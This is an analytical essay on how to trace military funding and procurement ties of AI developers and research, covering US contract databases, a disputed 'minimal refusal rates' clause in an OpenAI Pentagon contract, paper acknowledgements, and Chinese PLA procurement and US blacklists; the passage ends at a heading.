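When the Pentagon buys software with another company's AI model inside it, the public record usually names the seller of the software. The seller's payments to the model's developer are private. Toh and Ayoub report that Anthropic provided its model Claude to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. A search for Anthropic would find the July 2025 award, but might well miss the use of Claude inside Maven, which was far closer to military operations.

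Official announcements sometimes reveal these routes. In its July 2025 release announcing the four awards, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office mentioned that staff could already use AI models through an Army workspace powered by a company called Ask Sage, and through Maven and other data platforms that had models embedded in them. The office did not say which developers had supplied the models.

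Some of Palantir's own sales may also be recorded under other companies' names. In 2025 the Army merged 75 awards into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. According to ExecutiveGov, the deal waives "reseller pass-through fees", which suggests that intermediaries handled some of the earlier sales. The best way to find such ties is to look for partnership announcements between an AI developer and an established contractor, then search the contractor's records. The amount that reaches the developer will usually remain unspecified.

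### False entries and missing ones

The databases can also contain payments that never happened, particularly subawards, which are payments that a prime contractor passes on to another organisation. A security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, entered two false $1 subawards to OpenAI to expose a flaw in the reporting system. He told Poulson that he could have entered any amount. Lovelace had reported the flaw to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025, but the entries were still public in spring 2026. Some years earlier, Poulson had found a $1 billion subaward on USAspending from Palantir to itself. Its description named a homeless shelter and the person who had created the entry, a former contracting officer, who admitted by phone to having done so. The entry later disappeared from the site.

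Some simple checks would catch entries like these. A genuine subaward should match a real prime award, with consistent dates, the right agency and a value no greater than the prime award's. The payer and the recipient should normally be different organisations. A $1 payment or a description unrelated to the contract is a reason to ask the prime contractor about it. But Lovelace expects a malicious forger to disguise the payment, for instance as a payment to a small church, and a modest sum with a plausible description would pass most of these checks. So a subaward with no second source should not be enough to move a project from "unspecified" to "yes".

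Real awards can also be missing from public records. Toh and Ayoub found no public procurement record for Palantir's contract to build Titan, an Army targeting system, although the trade press had reported it. They also found that the Pentagon had deleted its official records of the $484 million ECS Federal contract. Tech Inquiry, a research group, had saved the only public copy before the deletion. Saving a dated copy of every record takes a few seconds, and that copy may become the only evidence of the award.

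### Announcements and the agreements of May 2026

Announcements are quicker than databases and sometimes cover deals that the databases omit, but they give less information about what happens afterwards. From the Pentagon's announcement of a 2023 contract between Palantir and US Special Operations Command, Toh and Ayoub could give the ceiling, $463 million, but they had to list the amount obligated as unknown.

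The agreements of 1 May 2026 for classified networks show that an announcement can identify the companies involved, but that the list may change within hours. An early report, MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), listed seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A few hours later the office of the Pentagon's technology chief added Oracle in a post on X, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle (2026) issued its own announcement the same day. The War Department release now names all eight companies, so articles that give seven probably rely on the earlier list.

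The eight companies may not all have signed contracts by then. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract while others were still finalising theirs. "Reached an agreement" is therefore safer wording than "signed a contract" for any company without a separate document showing that it signed one.

The Pentagon disclosed that the companies would provide AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. It described the purpose as "lawful operational use". It did not publish the terms or say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained that the department had still released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards against misuse.

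Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the eight companies as a mix of suppliers of open-source models, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An infrastructure company might host another developer's model without changing it, so readers can't tell from the announcement alone whose AI the military is using, or for what purpose.

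### Budget papers and large totals

Budget papers describe programmes rather than suppliers. They can show that money exists for a kind of work before any contract appears, but they seldom show which AI project will receive it. Their categories also change, which makes it hard to compare years. In Toh and Ayoub's compilation, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from $927 million for fiscal year 2020 to $1.8 billion for 2025. For 2026 they found no comparable AI figure, only $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That is about seven times the 2025 figure, but it includes the cost of the drones themselves and leaves out AI for maintenance, administration and many other uses.

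The most quoted total needs similar care. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon has allocated some $75 billion or more to AI-driven programmes since 2016. The full report by Toh and Ayoub says only that spending forecasts suggest costs "could surpass" that amount. Its examples include the headset contract, with a ceiling of $22 billion, and the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir. According to the report's appendix, obligations on these two contracts came to $210 million, less than 1% of their combined ceilings. The $75 billion is therefore too high as a measure of money already committed, though it may understate the scope of AI-driven programmes because it leaves out secret ones and those where the use of AI is unclear.

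The appendix lists 12 notable Palantir contracts, most of them with the military, and gives both the ceiling and the obligations for 11 of them. On those 11, the government had obligated about $1.6 billion, or 12% of the combined ceiling of $13.4 billion. Without the $10 billion Army agreement, the share rises to 46%. The Army had obligated 96% of the ceiling on its Vantage data platform, but less than 1% on the $10 billion agreement. Because the share varies so much between contracts, spending can't be estimated by applying a standard discount to the ceiling.

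Toh and Ayoub's main finding from the procurement data is that Palantir and Anduril have grown faster than almost all other large defence contractors. The researchers took the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in 2025 and calculated each one's median annual growth rate from 2016 to 2025. Anduril came first, with 143%, and Palantir fifth, with 54%. The appendix lists contracts but doesn't explain the statistical method, so readers have to piece it together from the main text and the chart notes.

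This comparison favours companies that did well. A contractor that grew quickly until 2022 and then collapsed would not be among the top 100 in 2025, so its bad years would not count. Several of the other fast growers are construction companies, which suggests that rapid growth isn't unique to AI.

The researchers' second comparison is less open to this objection. It starts in the year each company first passed $10 million in defence revenue and compares the company with the 20 contractors whose revenues were closest to its own that year. Palantir's defence revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, or about 34% a year, and Anduril's grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80% a year. Both far outgrew their peers, so the finding that they grew exceptionally fast seems sound, although they remain small beside Lockheed Martin, which took in $76 billion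 in 2025.

The figures measure all of a company's defence revenue, not just its AI work. A drone sale counts in full even if the AI is a small part of the product. The totals don't show how the military used a system or how well it worked. They also leave out companies whose models reach the military inside someone else's software. Poulson's findings are only a partial check on Toh and Ayoub's, because Toh and Ayoub thank him for his research and expertise in defence procurement.

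### Asking for the documents

If databases and announcements don't provide enough information, the next step is a freedom of information request, a legal demand for government records that a court can enforce. The law lets agencies withhold classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which together can cover most of an AI contract. Agencies may also refuse to release any records on a subject. For example, Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot that used AI to analyse drone footage, but decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after its staff protested. In 2019 the Pentagon declared all of Google's work on the project exempt from disclosure, according to a report by The Intercept cited by Toh and Ayoub.

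The Intercept's later lawsuit over the July 2025 agreements was more successful. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the news organisation obtained the original agreements and their amendments.

The agreements cover more than the sale of software. Biddle reports that all four provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on operations and threats, to "inform development / release of technologies". The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was also to report, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

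Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. The companies were also to forecast the risks of coming AI models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

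Given these details, a careful coder would find "sale" too narrow a label for an arrangement in which a supplier helps shape the customer's strategy and receives briefings that may influence its own products. But the papers cannot show how many briefings took place or whether any changed a model. Finding out would take meeting records or testimony from people who were there.

The gaps in the papers also need careful reading. The government blacked out its descriptions of work added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff and has a section called "System Oversight" whose text is entirely hidden. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. This difference would be important if the papers were complete, but The Intercept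 was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks. So far, the comparison is between OpenAI's later contract and its rivals' earlier ones.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most disputed passage in the release concerns how readily OpenAI's models would refuse military requests. In version P00003 of the contract, the section on deliverables includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The text doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

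The Intercept had good reasons to treat this as the final contract. It had asked the Pentagon only for executed documents, meaning those signed and brought into force, and had told it to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of an expanded version P00003. When Biddle asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the clause was in the final agreement, the lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.

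Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account and later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

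OpenAI's denial was broader than the Pentagon's. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had never agreed to such language, that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the clause when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's statement would be literally true even if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February before a later version replaced it, but Evans's would be false. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the full executed contract, which would have settled whether the clause was ever in force.

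The next version, an amendment OpenAI signed on 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it. It is still unclear whether the parties kept the clause or replaced it with something quite different.

Both sides' accounts agree that the language was proposed at some stage, and Evans attributed the proposal to the department, so the Pentagon almost certainly asked for minimal refusal rates. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted them. The lawyer's first confirmation and the signed document of 6 February are evidence that it did. But drafts and final texts of a contract change can carry the same number, so a signature on version P00003 doesn't prove that the parties signed this text. The lawyer's reversal weakens the first confirmation but doesn't prove the second account, because it came after the company had learned of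 the story. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit doesn't affect what the released pages contain.

A searcher with a similar document should check it for signatures and dates, and check that any separate signature page refers to the same text. The contract's entry in the procurement data may show when a modification with that number took effect and how much money it added. Later modifications can also help if they quote or delete the earlier wording. If these checks don't show what was agreed, the searcher should record the request separately from the agreement. In this case, the record would say that the Pentagon sought minimal refusal rates, that OpenAI denies accepting them, and that the executed text is not public.

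## Reading research papers and calls for proposals

Papers can often show which university team a grant paid for. The acknowledgements, a short paragraph near the end of most papers, are the place to start because they usually give the grant numbers. The author list also gives each author's employer. A co-author from the Naval Research Laboratory is evidence of joint work even if the Navy paid the others nothing.

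Patents can also help identify military ties. Under US law, a university or company that patents an invention made with a federal grant or contract must state in the patent that the government supported the work. This rule doesn't automatically apply to "other transaction" agreements, so an invention may have a military tie even if its patent lacks the statement.

Some research teams state their military connections in the opening lines of their papers. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership between that department and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The partnership aims to expand the country's competitive advantage "in the defense and civilian sectors". The partners release large public datasets and set challenge problems, hoping outsiders will produce open-source solutions.

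### One acknowledgement, read closely

Most acknowledgements are harder to interpret. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), a paper about extracting scientific claims from National Science Foundation (NSF) award records, acknowledges four funders.

| Funder | Type of body | Award number |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Civilian government agency | CCF 2442421 |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI2050 programme | Private philanthropy | G-25-67983 |
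| DARPA, SciFy programme | Military research agency | HR00112520300 |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Intelligence research agency | 56000026C0019 |

The DARPA number follows the same pattern as those in the procurement data, so the 25 stands for fiscal year 2025. The first six characters, HR0011, are the code of DARPA's contracting office. The 2 after the year marks a cooperative agreement, which is like a grant except that the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. Other common office codes are N00014 for the Office of Naval Research and FA9550 for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. But DARPA sometimes has an Army or Air Force office handle its awards, so a DARPA project can carry that office's code.

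IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not the Defense Department, so a coder needs a written rule on whether intelligence money counts. The IARPA contract's number seems to follow the same pattern, which would date it to fiscal year 2026. That year began in October 2025, seven months after the paper first appeared, so the authors probably added the line in a later version. A coder should read the latest version and note its date.

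SciFy is short for "scientific feasibility", and the programme is about how to judge whether scientific claims are feasible. The acknowledgement doesn't mention a military purpose. To find one, a reader has to look up the agency's call for proposals, the document that invites researchers to apply. These calls can be explicit. In its 2022 call for another programme, ECOLE, DARPA asked for AI that would help analysts with images and video during "time-sensitive, mission-critical DoD analytic tasks". A paper that credits ECOLE might mention only image recognition.

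*NSF-SciFy* also includes a standard disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of DARPA or the Department of Defense. This protects the agencies from responsibility for the conclusions, but it isn't evidence of who chose the topic. The acknowledgement also doesn't show how much each of the four funders gave, so DARPA may have paid for most of the work or only for one student's summer.

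### Counting across thousands of papers

To measure how common military funding is, researchers use databases that cover millions of papers. No single database is complete, so some researchers merge several. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* describes a collection that combines six sources, with duplicates removed. The sources include the commercial databases Dimensions and Web of Science, China's main academic database and the preprint site arXiv.

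Matching the funders' names takes the most work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted papers funded by companies, but the same method would work for armed forces. They took 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and traced citations to and from them in Scopus, a database that extracts funders mainly from acknowledgements. This produced 78,333 funder names. They checked the more frequent names by hand and merged variants, which left a standard list of 216 companies. They then used software to search the rarer names for any that contained a name on the list.

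Military organizations are hard to find by text search because researchers often abbreviate their names. If the search ignores capitalization and matches parts of words, "ARO" (Army Research Office) would also find Sweden's Karolinska Institute, and "ARL" (Army Research Laboratory) would find Germany's Carl Zeiss Foundation. Searching only for full names would avoid these errors but miss papers that use only the abbreviation.

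Missing acknowledgements are a larger problem. Gnewuch and Ruas found a funder in Scopus for 61% of the papers in their sample and labelled the rest "non-funded", although they note that authors sometimes forget or omit to disclose funding. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They could obtain both a funding country and an agency for only 15.3% of the papers.

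That figure probably depends as much on the software as on how often authors disclosed their funders. Most of these papers were about language, and Scopus listed a funder for 64% of the language papers in the other study. When Hao and colleagues tested their software on a different item, the number of processors used, human readers found it in 172 papers and the software in only 116. Also, about a tenth of the sample were rejected or withdrawn papers, which authors normally submit anonymously and without acknowledgements. So when software finds no funder, the right code is "unspecified".

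Counts can also be too high, because a keyword search doesn't separate thanks for funding from thanks for other help. *NSF-SciFy* thanks the NSF once for money and once for making its data public. A grant to one author can also make a whole team look military-funded. Sireesh Gururaja, a co-author of a 2024 paper highly critical of military research funding, thanked the military for partly supporting his work but added that the money "was not specifically associated with this project". Software that looks for funders would probably count the paper as military-funded.

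Searching by employer avoids some of these problems but has its own. Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, looked for papers by authors at Defense Department organisations or at research centres the department sponsors. They chose this approach partly because the open database they used, OpenAlex, had little information on funding. One sponsored centre is part of the Stevens Institute of Technology. A search for the centre's name found nothing, while a search for the institute found more than 10,000 papers. The centre's director said that most of its researchers give only the institute's name, and supplied a list of about 400 papers that came from the centre. Because about 96% of the institute's papers came from outside the centre, Probasco and Toney excluded them all, including the centre's 400.

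### How many AI papers have military support

The most direct figure for AI is fairly low. Defense Department grants supported 4.4% of highly cited American AI papers published in 2021, according to the Dimensions data used to settle a public forecasting contest question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021). "Highly cited" meant the top 10% by citations, and a paper counted as American if any author worked at an American institution.

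This percentage probably understates total military support. RAND Forecasting Initiative clarified during the contest that the data included grants and cooperative agreements, but the definition did not cover procurement contracts or the salaries of scientists in military laboratories. The sample also included company papers, which seldom credit a defence grant, so the share among university papers was probably higher.

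The 4.4% is compatible with the 2020 survey, in which six of eight AGI projects at American universities had military ties. The survey counted a project if it had any tie, even an old one, whereas the percentage includes only papers that a grant supported. A laboratory with one Navy grant and 50 papers might count as having a military tie in the survey but contribute only two papers to the percentage.

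Grant records show how important AI is to military funders. CSET's *Spurring Science* reports that roughly a quarter of the grants from each of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments were for AI research, compared with about 9% across the whole US government. Even so, the armed services support only a small share of the best-known AI papers.

Probasco and Toney's figures cover joint authorship in all fields, not just AI. They found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with an author at a Defense Department organisation or sponsored centre. Among the 100,158 whose institutions they checked by hand, 31% had a co-author from outside, and 83% of those joint papers included someone from a university. Military medical institutions were among those that published the most. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) reports that within AI, the US Army's co-authors in 2018 included the military's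 own medical university, so a military co-author may be a doctor studying patients.

Less evidence is available outside the United States. Gnewuch and Ruas separated companies from all other funders, but did not separate defence ministries from civilian agencies. The three funders that appeared most often in their data were the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the main British and German research funders, all civilian. This suggests that European researchers depend less on military money than Americans do, but doesn't give a percentage. Gnewuch and Ruas have published their full list of funders with the number of papers for each, so a reader could identify the defence bodies and calculate one.

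### What the military asks for

Acknowledgements show who paid for research, but not what the funder hoped to get from it. To find that out, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied calls for proposals in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They began with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, narrowed them to the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then kept only PDF documents, which left 7,187. The calls date from late 2007 to late 2023.

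They used software to decide what to read. A search engine found keywords, and another program grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed programmes that the department reissues every year or so. They also sorted passages into 40 themes with a topic model, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur together. They then read a selection closely, focusing on three basic research programmes and on DARPA calls that mentioned both AI and the battlefield.

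Widder and colleagues argue that calls for "basic research" enlist academics in military aims. The US Department of Defense's 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but also required it to relate to "long-term national security needs". One of the programme's objectives was to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call to historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could support "field artillery targeting". Widder and colleagues think that applicants learn to frame their problems in the department's terms to improve their chances, and can then regard their work as unconnected with war because it is labelled "basic".

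They also found a pattern that they call "one small problem", in which the writer of a call praises a technique, then presents a weakness in it as a reason for more research. In a 2021 call, for instance, the writer praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) at games such as chess, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The department's attitude to deep learning changed in a similar way. In a 2018 call, officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. After about 2020, officials still listed its flaws but wrote as if its adoption were inevitable.

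Some of the fellowship's aims moved closer to combat over time. In 2016 its neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later years the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

The quotations are good evidence of what officials wanted, at least in the calls that Widder and colleagues read. They are much weaker evidence of how common such language is, because the researchers, who describe their analysis as "indicative", chose calls for close reading and did not count phrases across all 7,187 documents. They also didn't trace the funding to the winning proposals and the resulting papers, so they can't show that anyone's research changed. An applicant might add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the work they had already planned.

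### Who sets the direction

Many academics would say that agency money mostly pays for research they would have chosen anyway. Fitzgerald and colleagues found stated intellectual goals in nearly all the military-linked projects they surveyed, which gives this view some support. But researchers might state the same goals even if a funder had gradually steered their work.

Widder and colleagues' own material offers better support. They found that the department tended to include techniques in its calls after they had become prominent in academic research. For example, a 2024 call concentrated on generative adversarial networks, a way of training two models against each other that academics had invented ten years earlier. In such cases the department was following the researchers. Widder and colleagues accept that influence runs both ways and call the relationship "mutual enlistment".

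The most informative test would compare teams that narrowly won funding with teams that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be similar in quality and interests. If only the winners' later papers moved towards the military problems in the call, the money probably changed the direction of their research. If both groups continued as before, the academics' view would look right. The agencies have the rankings needed for this comparison, but an outsider might have to request them. Reviewers' comments would also show whether an applicant lost marks for ignoring military relevance.

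Even a clear result would settle only part of the dispute. A professor may choose a topic freely and still produce something that the Navy later puts into a weapon, and Widder and colleagues object to that as well. Assessing this objection would require checking whether, after the grant, a military laboratory took up the method, the team received applied research money to continue, and defence contractors cited the work in their patents. It would be premature for me to judge without such evidence, but military benefit seems easier to establish than steering, because the department states the benefit it wants in the calls.

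### What papers no longer show

All these methods depend on researchers publishing their work and naming their funders, and leading companies increasingly do neither. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of top AI conference papers with company funding rose to 11% in 2020 but fell to 9% by 2022. They suggest that companies are moving to cheaper and faster outlets, such as reports on their own websites. Companies can leave out of these reports whatever they prefer not to discuss, and no conference reviewer will ask for it.

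A company that does publish seldom has an outside funder to acknowledge, because it pays its researchers from its own revenue and investment. If some of that revenue comes from a defence ministry, the acknowledgements won't show it. For example, someone could read every paper OpenAI has published without learning of its contract with US Cyber Command.

Conference sponsorship is another way to find company ties. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main conferences on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, between 2004 and 2024. They searched each sponsor's website, then the wider web, then databases of arms and surveillance companies. They found that 44% had military or surveillance ties, and that about 30% of those did not disclose them publicly. The 44% includes companies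 that sell only surveillance technology, so the share with military ties is lower. A tie may also belong to a part of the company unconnected to its research. Still, the method can identify companies whose papers name no funder, as long as they keep sponsoring conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas expect that some may stop, since they no longer need conferences to get attention.

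## Tracing ties in China and other countries

Claims about Chinese AI projects often begin with military-civil fusion, a policy under which the government encourages the civilian and defence sectors to share technology and resources. Its predecessor dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping urged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, the policy aims to have the PLA, China's military, draw on civilian technology and to have civilian companies compete for contracts that used to go to state-owned arms makers.

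Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, although their goals appear unchanged, so a search for it will miss recent ties. The phrase can also suggest ties that don't exist, because the policy shows what the government wants, and private companies still face high barriers to military work. Establishing a tie requires a record that links the particular project to a military body.

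### Military procurement notices

The most direct record of a tie is a PLA notice naming the winner of a contract. An early CSET study found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records (about 0.5%) that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. McFaul and colleagues later collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth, because the second study covered two years instead of one, included services, and left out purchases by the defence companies.

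McFaul and colleagues found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, which also extracted the winners, bidders and prices. They checked a sample by hand. They counted a notice as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This definition is broad enough to include some virtual reality platforms and logistics systems, so a company on their list may have sold the PLA something very different from an AI model.

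3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Number with at least two contracts | Total published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
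| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Private business appears to be the PLA's main source of AI when measured by number of suppliers, but not by money. Among repeat suppliers, 72% report no state ownership, while state-owned companies, 12% of the suppliers, won 63% of the money. The 72% figure also relies on what companies say about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these 243 suppliers almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

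The notices also exclude secret contracts, a batch from early 2023 is missing, and about a quarter give no price. The PLA disguises some purchases with phrases such as "a certain type of UAV" (a drone), so a notice may identify the seller but not what the product is for. McFaul and colleagues report that the number of notices rose by 16% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but their counts of 1,039 and 1,249 give a rise of 20%.

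### Defence laboratories and clearances

Many Chinese universities run laboratories for defence research, and some hold official clearances to do secret work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has collected this information since 2019 in its China Defence Universities Tracker. The first edition identified nearly 200 defence laboratories across nearly 100 civilian universities, according to ThePrint. It also identified 400 research fields that the government had designated as having "defence characteristics".

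ASPI rates most institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains that its analysts consider the number of defence laboratories and research topics, partnerships with arms makers, the government agency that supervises the university, any known cases of espionage, and other factors case by case. They rated Shanghai University high partly because of its links to China's territorial claims at sea, which may be a good reason for caution but is not evidence of a military tie. A coder should therefore record the individual facts from an entry but not the rating.

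The US State Department helped pay for the 2019 launch, so readers have reason to check ASPI's sources. Most are Chinese universities' and agencies' own web pages, some of which disappeared after the launch. ASPI has kept the dead links because some are the last public evidence of, for example, a university's clearance level.

McFaul and colleagues' contract data provide a partial test of the ratings. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI-related contracts, ASPI had rated 29 high or very high and 14 medium or low, and had not covered the other eight. Checking only for high or very high ratings would therefore have missed 43% of these universities. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. ASPI has since updated many ratings, so the current tracker might miss fewer. McFaul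 and colleagues don't report how many highly rated universities won no contracts, so their data can only test whether the ratings miss suppliers.

A rating for a whole university is a poor guide to one team. Tsinghua University is rated very high and won seven of the contracts, but many of its AI researchers may have had no part in them. Unless a notice, paper or laboratory web page names the team, the right code is "unspecified".

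### Papers, patents and company filings

Joint papers can show that researchers worked with a military institute, but a single paper is weak evidence of a lasting relationship. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reports that some Chinese universities' only joint work with Iranians in critical or dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) was one publication. A table that records only whether a joint paper exists would not distinguish these universities from those with dozens.

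Patents can reveal more about the purpose of research. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds patents on drone clustering and on algorithms for air combat. These patents are good evidence of military-relevant research, though a patent alone doesn't show that the People's Liberation Army paid for the work or uses it.

Company filings help to trace owners. Among companies reporting no state ownership, iFlytek Digital had the most contracts, with 20. It had been a subsidiary of iFlytek, a developer of speech recognition, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021. McFaul and colleagues cite a report that the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives, which makes a continuing link likely despite the sale. The next step would be to find out whether the military products also used iFlytek's models or engineers.

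### How two medical links changed the Chinese figure

A broad rule for identifying military ties can greatly affect a small national total, as in the 2020 survey of AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found five projects based in China and coded two as having military ties. They based both codes, for the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, on links with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

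These two codes put the Chinese share at 40%. The American share was only about 20%, with seven ties among the American projects, which made up almost half of the survey's 72. This is weak evidence that Chinese AGI research was twice as militarised as American. If the rule had excluded links with military medical bodies, the Chinese share would have fallen to zero, and the American share, which rests mostly on research grants and contracts, would have stayed about the same. Neither Chinese figure is very reliable, because the survey had only five Chinese projects and three of them were "unspecified".

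Excluding medical links would be a mistake, because military doctors also study how to improve soldiers' performance and connect brains to machines. It would be better to keep the "yes" and record the purpose as medical, or as unspecified if the documents don't make it clear.

Later evidence has also made one of the two codes look more reasonable. The brain-inspired intelligence centre began as a programme of the Institute of Automation, which won five of the AI-related contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data. One was for algorithms to process audio and another for algorithms to detect magnetic anomalies, probably for use in advanced sensors. The institute therefore has a clear military tie, but McFaul and colleagues' description of the notices doesn't show whether the centre did any of the work. These contracts belong in the institute's entry, with a note in the centre's.

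### How the American lists work

News reports often describe a Chinese company as "blacklisted" by the United States. The term can refer to any of several lists, which officials make in different ways and for different purposes.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Entity List to control exports. Anyone who wants to send controlled American goods or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to add. They need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of becoming involved.

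Those activities need not be military. The bureau listed iFlytek in 2019 over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. When it added the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering in 2022, officials cited the institute's work on AI chips for China's military modernisation. Only the second entry is direct evidence of a military tie. Absence from the list is even weaker evidence that an organisation has no such tie, since McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data were under no American sanctions.

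Each year the US defence secretary must name the "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon's list of these companies is often called the 1260H list, after the section of the law that created it. A ban on the Pentagon signing contracts directly with them took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Other laws bar them from certain contracts and grants from the departments of energy and homeland security. American businesses can still buy from them, but many are likely to hesitate.

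The legal definition is much wider than the name suggests. It covers any "military-civil fusion contributor", which can include a company that knowingly receives Chinese government help through science programmes begun by China's military planning bodies. In 2024 Congress added companies affiliated with the PLA, with the agency that oversees state-owned enterprises, or with certain other bodies, and those the Chinese government has designated a "Single Champion". A company's location can also count. Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, complained that thousands of companies, including Amazon Web Services and Volvo, might qualify just by building in a designated fusion zone. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that the judge read the law to mean that residence in such a zone is enough to make a company a contributor.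 But the judge accepted that the Pentagon must also find a "meaningful connection" to the Chinese military before listing a company.

The length of the Pentagon's 1260H list can overstate how many separate corporate groups it covers. The Pentagon added 65 entities in June 2026, but 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed and only 17 were new parent companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

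The Pentagon's list of companies aiding China's military can change between versions, so it also helps to check which one is being used. Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon posted a list naming both companies in February 2026, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* reported that the June version restored two memory-chip makers omitted from the February one.

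The Pentagon also keeps a list of universities and laboratories, known as the 1286 list. It once named mainly military academies and defence laboratories but now includes Chinese civilian universities, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data.

### A contested listing: DJI

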